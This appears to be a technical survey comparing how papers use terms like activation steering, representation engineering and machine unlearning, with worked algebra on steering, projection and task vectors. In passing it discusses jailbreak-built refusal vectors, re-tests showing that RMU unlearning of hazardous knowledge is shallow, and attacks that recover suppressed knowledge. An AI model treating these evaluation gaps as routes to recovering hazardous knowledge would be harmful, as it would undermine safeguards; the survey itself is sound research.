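A change of name matters more when it suggests a different result. *MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents activation steering as unlearning for models that process images and text, and renames the steering vector an "erasure direction". This vector is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests it refuses and on harmful requests that use jailbreaks and altered images to make it comply. It is therefore a direction for refusing, and refusal was also one of CAA's seven original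 behaviours. Unlike CAA, MLLMEraser adds a formula fitted so that the vector applies in full to the forget set and shrinks to almost nothing on the retain set. But the weights stay the same, and Ding and colleagues describe the erasure as happening "at the response level", which is less than the name "erasure direction" could easily lead a reader to expect.

### One name for different procedures

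The name "CAA" is also used for different procedures. The original method adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, but not in the prompt itself. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) says it follows the original methodology, but it adds the vector at every position, including those in the prompt. Its findings about how CAA works in larger models are therefore about a variant and may not hold for the original.

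Short descriptions make such changes hard to notice. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) sums up CAA as v′ = v + αr, where v is the activation and r is the difference of means. The formula is correct, but it doesn't specify the positions where the vector is added, so it can describe methods that differ in this respect. *REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites the CAA paper for the same kind of formula but adds its vector only once per response, at the last position before the model starts to answer. This isn't mislabelling, because *REVEAL* gives its method a new name.

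The same paper can also be cited under different author names or titles. Some reference lists put the CAA paper under Rimsky and others under Panickssery, because its first author has published under both surnames. The activation addition paper changed its title, so a reader who saw both titles could take them for two papers. Its announcement, *ActAdd: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, has the older wording, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) still cites the paper as *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*.

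The content of the activation addition paper also changed. In the CAA paper, Panickssery and colleagues write that activation addition "was only tested on GPT-2-XL", but the current version of the activation addition paper also reports tests on OPT and LLaMA-3. On OPT, the method reduced average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

### LoRRA and the wider meanings of both terms

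LoRRA, short for low-rank representation adaptation, trains a model to produce steered activations without any steering at run time. Each training example is an ordinary instruction and its answer in three versions: a neutral one, one with a request for the desired behaviour and one with a request for the opposite. The original model processes all three. The difference between its activations on the last two is a contrast vector v, and the training target is h + αv, where h is the original activation on the neutral version. The target can also include a reading vector. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter to bring the model's activations on the neutral version close to the target, with the loss computed only at positions in the answer.

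In the worked example, the neutral activation was (2, 1) and the contrast vector was (4, −1). With α = 1, LoRRA would train the adapter to produce (6, 0) by itself. The result would match contrast-vector steering on this text, but the two can differ on other texts because steering recomputes the vector each time, while LoRRA relies on what the adapter learned. An operator can also switch off a steering vector between queries, whereas developers can merge LoRRA's adapter permanently into the weights. Zou and colleagues chose training to avoid computing contrast vectors during use, not to make the change permanent.

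LoRRA's training target has the same form as that of CUT, RMU's predecessor, which its designers called unlearning. The main differences are that CUT uses one fixed vector per topic and trains on hazardous texts, while LoRRA computes a new vector for every example and trains on general instructions.

"Steering" is just as broad. Turner and colleagues define activation engineering narrowly, but their review of "LLM steering" includes fine-tuning, changes to the prompt and changes to how the model picks its next word. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also treat prompting and fine-tuning as common ways to steer, and list steering vectors among several "representation-based techniques" for the same purpose. In this usage, steering is an aim, like unlearning, and a method called steering may or may not change the activations.

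### How method papers relate the two terms

Some papers treat representation engineering and activation steering as the same thing. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues referred to techniques "known as 'activation engineering' or 'representation engineering'". *ASA* has "Training-Free Representation Engineering" in its subtitle and calls its method an "Activation Steering Adapter". Wang and colleagues describe both fields together as offering "switchable and often interpretable control without retraining". That description fits most of the methods above but not LoRRA, even though they cite the paper that introduced it. *Implementing activation steering*, a guide for beginners, combines six possible names in the phrase "activation/representation steering/engineering/editing".

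Other papers treat steering as part of representation engineering. Du and colleagues describe representation engineering as a framework of two operations, reading and control, and list ITI, activation addition and CAA among its representative studies. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT*, write that representation engineering "aims to control behavior by editing model activations", and name CAA and ReFT as examples. ReFT learns small interventions on a model's activations through training. But the introduction to the same paper groups ReFT with LoRA, a fine-tuning method, because the changes both make are fixed after training, and discusses "activation steering techniques" separately.

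The 2023 representation engineering paper distinguished its subject from activation engineering, which Zou and colleagues described as applying vectors to frozen models. They also wanted to learn from reading representations and to introduce "representation tuning methods". By this definition, LoRRA is the reason for having a separate term, because it changes the weights. A reader who learned the term "representation engineering" from *ASA* would probably assume that a defence described that way left the weights unchanged, and would be wrong about LoRRA. None of these papers documents anyone making that mistake.

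### Reasons for the names and disputes over priority

The names reflect what each group wanted to contrast its work with. Turner and colleagues presented activation engineering as an alternative to prompt engineering that could bring out abilities prompts might miss. Li and colleagues stressed that their method acts at inference time, unlike approaches that need expensive training, and classed it as "activation editing", as opposed to weight editing. Zou and colleagues took their contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between neurons and another through patterns across whole populations of neurons. They chose "representation" to align with the second school. The Center for AI Safety's *Representation Engineering*, a summary for general readers, makes the same contrast between high-level patterns and connections between individual nodes. *Improving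 AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk based on the representation engineering paper and the later circuit breaking paper, presents both methods as examples of this top-down approach.

The papers mostly agree on which work came first. Turner and colleagues say that representation engineering came after their own work and that Li and colleagues developed ITI independently. Zou and colleagues cite activation addition as earlier work and describe their own methods as improvements. Both groups also claim to have defined a field, with Turner and colleagues "introducing" activation engineering and Zou and colleagues "identifying" representation engineering. Turner and colleagues trace the vector arithmetic to image models from 2016, in which adding a vector could make a face smile, and neither group claims to have invented it.

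Forum readers disagreed more sharply when activation addition first appeared as a post. Critics argued that it adapted a well-explored idea, and that it mattered little whether a method changed weights or activations, or whether it found a direction by averaging or training. They asked for direct comparisons. Defenders replied that the closest earlier method, which adds and subtracts differences between weights, requires fine-tuning, whereas activation addition needs only a pair of prompts and far less computation.

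The papers give some support to both sides. Li and colleagues note that shifting an activation along a probe's direction is equivalent to one step of training on that activation, which supports the critics' view that the methods are closely related. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one GPU to compute a CAA vector, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune the same model on 1,000 examples. CAA therefore took less time and hardware, though the difference is modest at this scale. Adding CAA to a fine-tuned model pushed its behaviour further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours tested, so the two methods were not simply interchangeable.

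Another forum post, *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, questions how much the 2023 representation engineering paper added to linear probes, a standard tool for reading concepts from activations. It argues that ordinary probes would probably read concepts about as well, but credits the paper with a useful framework and with combining reading and control in one method. It also calls the difference between two groups' average activations "equivalent to the ActAdd technique". The basic operation is the same, but activation addition as published uses a single pair of prompts. In the worked example, the group averages give (5, 5), while a single pair gives either (9, 2) or (1, 8).

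## The paper record on unlearning

"Machine unlearning" originally meant deleting the influence of particular training data from a model. A method succeeded if the resulting model matched one trained without that data. Papers on language models have since also used the term for lowering a model's benchmark score to chance and for stopping a model from writing certain text. All three uses are current in 2026, and a method that succeeds in one sense can fail in the others.

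### Deletion judged against retraining

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces research on unlearning to legal rules of this kind. Researchers often assume that the right extends to models trained on the data, but this is disputed. A company could comply by retraining its model from scratch without the person's data, but doing that for every request would be very expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper procedures with the same result. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a 2001 paper had already studied the problem as "decremental learning".

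Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, thought the most convincing way to show that a data point no longer influences a model was to retrain the model without it. They also accepted evidence that the model could have come from such retraining. Thudi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, objected that different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove that unlearning took place. They concluded that someone has to audit the procedure.

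Yoon and colleagues set out the usual formal definition. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and two runs on the same data can give different models. Approximate unlearning only requires the distributions to be close. In one common version, every set S of possible models must satisfy

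Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose that S contains the models that know a certain phone number, and that 20% of retrained models know it because it also appears in data that nobody asked to delete. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between 18.1% and 22.1% of the unlearned models may know it too.

This standard allows a model to give an answer that someone hoped to suppress, as long as a retrained model would also give it. It can also require a model to lose an ability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If that data made the model better at mathematics in general, the unlearned model has to lose that improvement, not just refuse to repeat the original solutions.

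Meeting the standard does not guarantee privacy either. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* reports that, for some tasks, any method that meets a definition that perfect retraining satisfies exposes the people who did not ask for deletion. For these tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct almost all of the training data.

### How the test of success changed

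In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) aimed to make language models stop giving undesirable answers, which they thought was the best they could achieve. They said explicitly that they were not trying to match a retrained model. For copyrighted text, they accepted any unrelated output, including unreadable strings, which a retrained model would have no reason to produce.

The following year, the WMDP benchmark introduced a different test. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted models to do no better than chance on questions about hazardous topics, while keeping their other abilities. They did not start from a known set of training data to delete, so there was no model retrained without that data to compare with. Yoon and colleagues therefore say that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability.

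Later papers read more into the score. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes accuracy as reflecting whether the model has "truly forgotten". *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into one figure,

√((biology² + cybersecurity²) / 2).

A model that guesses scores about 25% on both biology and cybersecurity, for a combined score of 25. A hypothetical model with 5% on biology and 25% on cybersecurity would get 18 and seem to have forgotten more. But with four options per question, a model that consistently scored 5% would have to recognise many of the right answers to avoid them, so "lower is better" stops making sense below chance.

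Other benchmarks check what the model writes. MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter books, scores some of its tests with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording in two texts matches in the same order. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero, while a retrained model might score higher because it could still give partly correct answers. MUSE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one only in its test for privacy leaks. TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious people, was built around a comparison with a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU without that comparison.

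The same model can pass one of the three tests and fail another. Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to delete an article, and a model retrained without the article answers 40% of four-option questions about it correctly because other articles report some of the same facts. Three candidate models would fare as follows.

| Candidate | Matches the retrained model? | Accuracy at chance? | Avoids writing about the contents? |
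|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 40% correctly and writes what the other articles report | Yes | No | No |
| Answers 25% correctly and writes gibberish | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers 40% correctly but writes only "I don't know" | No | No | Yes |

Some definitions require even more, or several things at once. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) requires permanent removal, so that nobody can recover the information by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) defines unlearning as changing the weights to "eliminate or suppress" knowledge, and says the model should no longer "exhibit or retain" it. However, the attackers it considers can only ask the model questions, so their failure would reveal little about what the model retains. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still uses the original meaning, defining success as coming as close as possible to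 the retrained model.

Most of this literature is recent. An appendix to the extended version of Cooper and colleagues' paper lists 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024, 428 of them from 2024. Of the 790 papers since 2016, only 106 mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. That figure excludes papers that mention either only in the main text, so it understates how many still refer to the legal origin.

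### Removal and suppression

Cooper and 36 colleagues from machine learning, law and policy argue that "unlearning" now covers two very different goals. One is removal, which means eliminating the effect of chosen training data from the model's weights. The other is suppression, which means keeping chosen content out of the model's outputs.

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it without that data. Some methods organise the original training so that a deletion request requires repeating only part of it. Others adjust the finished weights and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result resembles a retrained model. Nearly all the methods with such proofs were developed for simpler models, such as classifiers, and do not carry over easily to generative AI. Suppression methods either train the model to avoid unwanted outputs or leave it unchanged and add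 something around it, such as a filter. Cooper and colleagues say that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are closer to alignment.

They also distinguish information in the training data from information a model can infer from it. If one training text says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia. A developer can delete either sentence from the training data, but not the inference, which isn't in the data. Broad concepts such as "Spiderman" or how to synthesise a toxic molecule draw on many texts and inferences and have no clear boundary.

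From this, Cooper and colleagues derive five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Suppressing outputs does not replace removing data | A law that calls for the deletion of training data might not accept a method that only hides it |
| Removing data does not reliably suppress outputs | A model retrained without a phone number may still generate it from general patterns in phone numbers |
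| A model is not equivalent to its outputs | A user enters facts about a person, and the model infers that person's health from data about similar people |
| A model is not equivalent to the uses of its outputs | A user combines a harmless detail about a chemical reaction with a recipe from elsewhere |
| Unlearning can have unintended consequences | Removing some facts changes the answers to seemingly unrelated questions |

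In US copyright law, a central question is whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and no program can settle that in every case. Removing the work from the training data may not prevent similar outputs. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, but some were personal photographs that showed Mickey Mouse, and it can still produce a recognisable image of him. Suppressing outputs is also difficult, because a filter needs information about Spiderman to recognise and block him. Both approaches can also prevent parodies and other lawful uses.

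In privacy law, the right method depends on the complaint. If a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about the person from data that others agreed to share. If the person fears exposure, what the model outputs matters more. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

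The hardest problem for safety is deciding what to remove. A developer can exclude the molecular structure of the smallpox virus from the training data, but formulas for some toxic molecules can be worked out from high-school chemistry. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt, which WMDP's multiple-choice questions do not test for.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each method against the specific law or policy it is meant to serve, and that the interested parties often actually want suppression. They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, not whether the result was perfect. They also say policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X".

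These arguments are conceptual, so they are strongest where they show that one goal does not imply another. The prediction that technical methods are unlikely to improve much soon is a judgement unsupported by measurements. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level to the distinction, where the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable.

Another problem with sorting methods by intention is that a method may not do what it was intended to do. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes fine-tuning that reverses the usual training goal as "removal-intended", but reports growing evidence that it only suppresses knowledge. It classes RMU as suppression. It also argues that no method that uses LoRA can truly erase knowledge, because the original weights stay frozen. By that reasoning, representation rerouting can't erase knowledge either, because it trains a LoRA adapter.

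### Preference training, steering and "test-time unlearning"

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) class RMU and circuit breakers as unlearning because both "substantially reduce the generation probability of harmful responses". By the same criterion, they include direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, when it is "appropriately configured". A smaller value of DPO's β setting makes training push the probabilities of the two answers further apart.

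The effect was measured with perplexity, which rises as the probability a model assigns to a text falls. On Llama-3.1-8B, the perplexity of a set of harmful answers was 1.80 without a defence. It rose to 2.71 after DPO with a large β and to about 1.4 million with a small β. It was about 31,500 after RMU and about 2 million after circuit breaking. DPO can therefore be ordinary preference training or unlearning, depending on β. High perplexity shows that the model has become very unlikely to write those answers, but not that the knowledge behind them is gone.

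Whether the paper's main finding counts as a success also depends on what "unlearning" means. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful requests and found that harmful answers to 100 other requests became improbable too. They call this a "ripple effect", in which a model that unlearns theft may also unlearn bomb-making. This is useful in a defence against jailbreaks, but it would be an error if the standard were retraining, because a model that had never read about theft could still have learned about bombs.

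MLLMEraser, which steers a model towards refusing, departs more clearly from the original meaning. Ding and colleagues call it "test-time unlearning", meaning that it acts only while the model runs. They present its reversibility as an advantage over earlier, irreversible methods. Reversibility helps an operator who may want to restore an answer later, but a person who has asked for deletion wants it to be permanent, and *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* requires permanence.

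Ding and colleagues also explain why their vector represents refusal. Ideally, they would have compared a model that had forgotten the information with one that remembered it, but producing the first would have required the resource-intensive training they wanted to avoid. They used refusals instead, reasoning that a model that refuses is not recalling anything in its response.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) call RMU itself "steering", although RMU adds nothing to the activations while the model runs. Their analysis assumes that training has worked and that every activation on forget-set text has moved to c · u plus a small random error, where u is RMU's random direction and c is its constant. The model's scores for possible next words are then partly random too. They argue that this randomness lowers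 the model's confidence and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers, and that a larger c could increase it.

They also found that RMU's training fails when the original activations are longer than c, which makes it less effective in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with a multiple of each activation's original length. With a multiple of 2, an activation of length 5 gets a target of length 10, and one of length 50 gets a target of 100. This account of how RMU disrupts answers fits the name "steering" and the label "internal representation obfuscation", which Yoon and colleagues give to RMU and circuit breakers, but it does not establish that the model has lost the knowledge.

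### A WMDP author's doubt about RMU

The Center for AI Safety, which led the work on WMDP, made a stronger claim on its 2024 web page about the benchmark. It contrasted unlearning with safeguards that teach a model to suppress or refuse, and said that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Its evidence was that after unlearning with CUT, RMU's predecessor, accuracy on WMDP fell to chance and jailbreaks failed to extract the information.

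*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi, July 2024) reported a short re-test that questioned how deep RMU's effect went. A co-author of the WMDP paper replied in a forum comment that the paper had tested RMU only with probes and the GCG attack because it mostly considered attackers who can fine-tune a model only through a company's service, where the company can apply unlearning afterwards. The commenter was no longer sure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better description.

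The person who answered instead distinguished refusal from both unlearning and circuit breaking. In their view, refusal works like a classifier in front of a capability that is still there, while the other two are meant to disrupt the capability itself. On that view, RMU would still be a form of unlearning even if it were called circuit breaking.

The comment shows that one of the paper's many authors had doubts about the name within months of publication. It was not a retraction, and the others may have disagreed. Re-tests are also open to question. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the model still had the knowledge or the test supplied it. Even so, chance accuracy and a few failed attacks were not enough to support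 the claim that RMU removes knowledge "altogether".

### Naming a method by its aim

There is a reasonable case for using "unlearning" for any method that aims to make a model forget something. The name is well established, many uses only require that the model not reveal certain content, and retraining a large model for comparison may be too expensive. Yoon and colleagues accept much of this, though they would prefer to reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion judged against retraining. They call it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a matching test. A paper that claimed data unlearning but reported only a low ROUGE score would still mislead its readers.

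Yao, Xu and Liu came close to meeting this condition in 2023. They said they were not trying to match a retrained model and described the outputs they wanted instead. Their title has no qualifier, but a reader of the paper can tell what they meant by success.

Qualifiers would only help if researchers agreed on them, and two proposals from 2026 conflict. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the examples illustrate. If a model has not memorised any of the examples, untraining can leave it unchanged, but unlearning still has to remove the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues recommend almost the reverse. If the behaviour is giving harmful answers, a method whose effect spreads from theft to bomb-making does what "unlearning" requires in that paper's terms,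 but deletes too much in Yoon and colleagues' terms.

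## Mathematical evidence on editing, task vectors and steering

Algebra can sometimes show whether two interventions with different names are the same. If both produce the same activations for every input, the model behaves identically under either. Three such results cover common ways of changing a language model, but many published methods do not meet their conditions.

### "Editing" and "task vector"

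"Editing" can mean changing weights, activations or even text. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from 2022, corrects a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. A rank-one matrix has the form ukᵀ, and it adds the vector u to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly the input contains the pattern k. If k is (1, 0), an input of (3, 5) adds 3u to the output, and an input of (0, 5) adds nothing. In ROME, k represents the subject of the fact, so the edit barely affects most other inputs.

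In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues used "editing" for a different operation, adding and subtracting differences between whole sets of weights. Other researchers, including those who designed ITI, speak of editing activations. In *VERS* (2026), Vitenko edits text. One trained model turns an activation into a written explanation, Vitenko changes the explanation's last paragraph, and another model turns both versions back into activations. The difference between these two activations becomes a steering vector.

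"Task vector" has also been used for two different things. Ilharco and colleagues used it for a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues used it for an activation that a model computes from a prompt containing a few worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. Learning a task from such examples without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Todd and colleagues called a closely related vector a "function vector".

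The activation-based versions are not interchangeable either. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, followed the original papers in taking task vectors from the activations between layers and function vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads. Across 12 classification benchmarks, function vectors had the higher average accuracy on Gemma-2-27B (85.0% against 81.5%), but task vectors had the higher average on the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B (66.0% against 56.9%).

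Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, say they use "task vector" only for activations, and report that rival definitions have sometimes led to contradictory results. Their definition is another difference of means, the average activation on one task minus the average over all tasks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, less carefully group the vectors of Ilharco, Hendel and Todd together as "steering vectors". Ilharco's vector has one entry for every weight in the model, often billions, so it can't be added to an activation with a few thousand entries.

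### A constant vector is a change of bias

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Many such layers then add a bias b, a stored vector that is the same for every input. If steering adds αv to the output every time, then

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv).

A developer can therefore get the same result by adding the vector while the model runs or by adding it to the bias once. In the following example, W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the bias is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (2, −1).

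| Input | Original output | Output plus steering vector | Output with the bias changed to (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (8, 0) | (5, 1) + (3, −1) = (8, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (8, 3) | (10, 2) | (7, 3) + (3, −1) = (10, 2) |

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to classify activation steering as a special case of updating a model's parameters. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) has both names in its title. Its code starts with a vector of zeros, trains it, and adds it to a layer's output at every position.

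However, Gemma and Llama models leave out the biases that this kind of conversion needs, as *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) points out. A layer without a bias always turns an input of zeros into an output of zeros, so no change to its weights can add the same vector to every output. A developer can add a bias to the model's design or accept an approximation. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) used an approximation for Gemma 3, adjusting a weight matrix so that its output included the desired shift as nearly as possible.

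The equivalence also fails if steering applies only to some words or some queries, because a layer adds its bias every time. Contrastive activation addition doesn't add its vector to the user's prompt, and GUARD-IT acts only on queries that resemble the forget set. VERS adds its vector only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning. This shortened the output on a test of school mathematics by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko's result doesn't show what would happen if a bias with the same values acted on every word.

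VERS also departs from a constant vector in its strength, which grows with the length of the activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N,

where N is a fixed direction of length 1. With α = 1 and N = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (8, 4), while (−3, −4) becomes (2, −4). Both shift by (5, 0), but an activation of zeros does not shift at all. No change to the weights and bias of a linear layer can do this. Any such change that shifts two opposite activations by (5, 0) must also shift the point halfway between them, which is zero, by (5, 0).

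*Model Whisper* (2025) uses "steering vector" in yet another sense, for a trained vector placed in front of the input as if it were an extra word. In the first attention layer, this mixes a fixed vector into each position's original output. The fixed vector's share of the mix depends on how much that position attends to the extra word. If the original output is (4, 2), the fixed vector is (0, 6) and its share is a quarter, the result is (3, 3). The share varies between positions, so adding a single bias to every position would not have the same effect.

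### Projecting out a direction

Suppose that (1, 1) is the direction for sentiment, so that positive reviews lie further along it than negative ones. Projecting this direction out of an activation removes the part of the activation that lies along it. When the activation has two numbers, this means subtracting their average from both. The output (6, 1) in the table above has an average of 3.5, so it becomes (2.5, −2.5).

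The developer can get the same result by projecting the layer's stored numbers in advance. The columns of W are (1, 0) and (2, 1), and both become (0.5, −0.5), as does the bias (1, 0). For the input (3, 1), the edited layer computes

3 × (0.5, −0.5) + 1 × (0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (2.5, −2.5).

If u is the direction scaled to length 1 and P = I − uuᵀ, then P(Wx + b) = (PW)x + Pb. The left side changes an activation each time the model runs, and the right side changes the weights and the bias once.

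*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses steering to reduce social bias, scaling the steering vector by how far each activation already lies along it. With a coefficient of −1 and a vector of length 1, this is projection, which removes the activation's component along the vector. For the output of a single linear layer, such steering is equivalent to changing the layer's weights, even though its strength varies with the input. Changing only the layer's bias term would not be enough, because the amount removed depends on the activation.

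In a language model, however, projection usually acts on the residual stream, to which many parts of the model contribute. The stream starts as the word embedding, the vector that represents each word. In each layer, the attention heads and the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, then add their outputs. Suppose the contributions are as follows.

| Part of the model | Contribution | After projection |
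|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Attention | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| MLP | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Total | (6, 4) | (1, −1) |

Projecting the total gives the same result as projecting each part and adding the results, so a developer can edit the weights instead of the activations, but only by editing every component that writes to the residual stream. If the developer leaves the MLP unedited, the total is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) + (3, 1) = (3, 1), which has an average of 2, so the sentiment is still present.

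A projection applied to activations also has to be applied after every contribution. Projecting at one layer removes only the sentiment information accumulated so far. Earlier layers have already used that information, and later layers can write it back.

Whether editing the MLP's matrix removes the direction also depends on the model's design. Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, partly by multiplying each entry by its own stored number. If those numbers are 2 and 1, a projected output of (2.5, −2.5) becomes (5, −2.5). The average rises from 0 to 1.25, so the edit no longer removes the direction.

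Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, found a related limit in models that match images to text. They multiply a model's final activation by a matrix, I + αA, which they can usually fold into the last layer's weights. Projection is the case where α = 1 and A = −uuᵀ. Folding worked directly for three model families, including CLIP. In SigLIP and SigLIP2, a second path carries part of the signal around the last layer, so no single matrix handles the whole activation, and they had to fit a different edit.

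### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco's task vector is δ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original, where θ stands for all the weights. Adding it to the original model makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it is meant to make the model worse:

θ_new = θ_original − λδ,

where λ sets the strength. Suppose that a model with the weights 1 and 2 has the weights 1.5 and 1 after fine-tuning on rude text. The task vector is (0.5, −1), and subtracting it at full strength gives the weights 0.5 and 3.

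This calculation has at least three names. Ilharco and colleagues call it "editing" in their paper's title, Park and Cho call it "negation" in theirs, and the MUSE benchmark includes it among the unlearning methods it compares. The formula is the same in each case, so no proof is needed. Two teams can still end up with different models if they fine-tune on different texts, choose different values of λ or subtract the vector in only some layers.

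The name "unlearning" can wrongly suggest that subtraction produces the same model as retraining without the rude text. If the original model had never seen that text, retraining without it would leave the weights at about 1 and 2, but subtraction moves them to 0.5 and 3. A developer who wants a politer model may need this change, but it takes the model further from the retrained one.

The toy model with weights 1 and 2 shows that subtracting a task vector also differs from adding a constant vector to the activations.

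| Input | Original activation | After subtracting the task vector | Shift | After adding the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
| (1, 3) | 7 | 9.5 | +2.5 | 8 |

The two shifts average +1, which is the best constant approximation if large errors count more than small ones. But adding +1 moves the activation in the wrong direction on the first input.

An ordinary task vector also works only on models that share its architecture and starting weights. To get around this, Park and Cho record how fine-tuning changes the similarity between sample images and texts, then look for an edit that produces the same change in another model. Negating a task learned on one model lowered another model's accuracy on that task by 35.2 percentage points and its score on an unrelated test by 4.5 points. They assume that a shared object lies behind all these changes and call it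 the "platonic task vector", which gives "task vector" a third meaning.

### Converting between steering and weight changes

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn weight changes into steering vectors by a more general version of the averaging in the table. They start with a LoRA adapter trained for some behaviour and calculate how fast each activation would change if they began to switch the adapter on. Averaging these rates over many inputs gives the steering vector. The vector only approximates the adapter, for two reasons. It applies the same shift to every input, which causes the error in the table, and activations in a deep network do not change in exact proportion to the adapter's strength. The bound on this second error grows with the square of that strength. Kunda and colleagues derive bounds for both errors and train their adapters to keep them small.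 Their vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than those of existing steering methods.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, also found that steering and fine-tuning match only for small changes. In their example, a block outputs x + ReLU(x), so 2 becomes 4 and −2 stays at −2. Fine-tuning can double the ReLU part, which turns the 4 into 6 and leaves the −2 unchanged. Steering that acts after the addition can only change the sum, so multiplying by 1.5 to get the same 6 also turns −2 into −3.

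"Steering" in that example means multiplying by a trained factor, which is broader than adding a fixed vector. Using this broader kind of trained steering, Adila and colleagues came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the average accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters. The models may still have given different answers despite their similar accuracy. Combining steering with weight changes improved results by up to 3.8%, which suggests that the two have somewhat different effects.

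Xu and colleagues put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors into one formula,

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb).

Fine-tuning can change both W and b, LoRA normally changes only W, and a steering vector changes only b. When Xu and colleagues varied the strengths on two models, all three methods showed a similar pattern. Preference for the target concept rose steadily and then levelled off, while the ability to give a coherent answer was highest near zero strength. The formula makes the methods easier to compare, but they aren't equivalent, because a change to b can't reproduce the effect of a change to W on every input.

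Steer2Edit, from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, converts in the other direction, from steering to editing. It begins with an ordinary difference of mean activations v between answers that show some attribute, such as truthfulness, and answers that do not. Each attention head and each MLP neuron then receives a rank-one edit to its output weights W,

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ.

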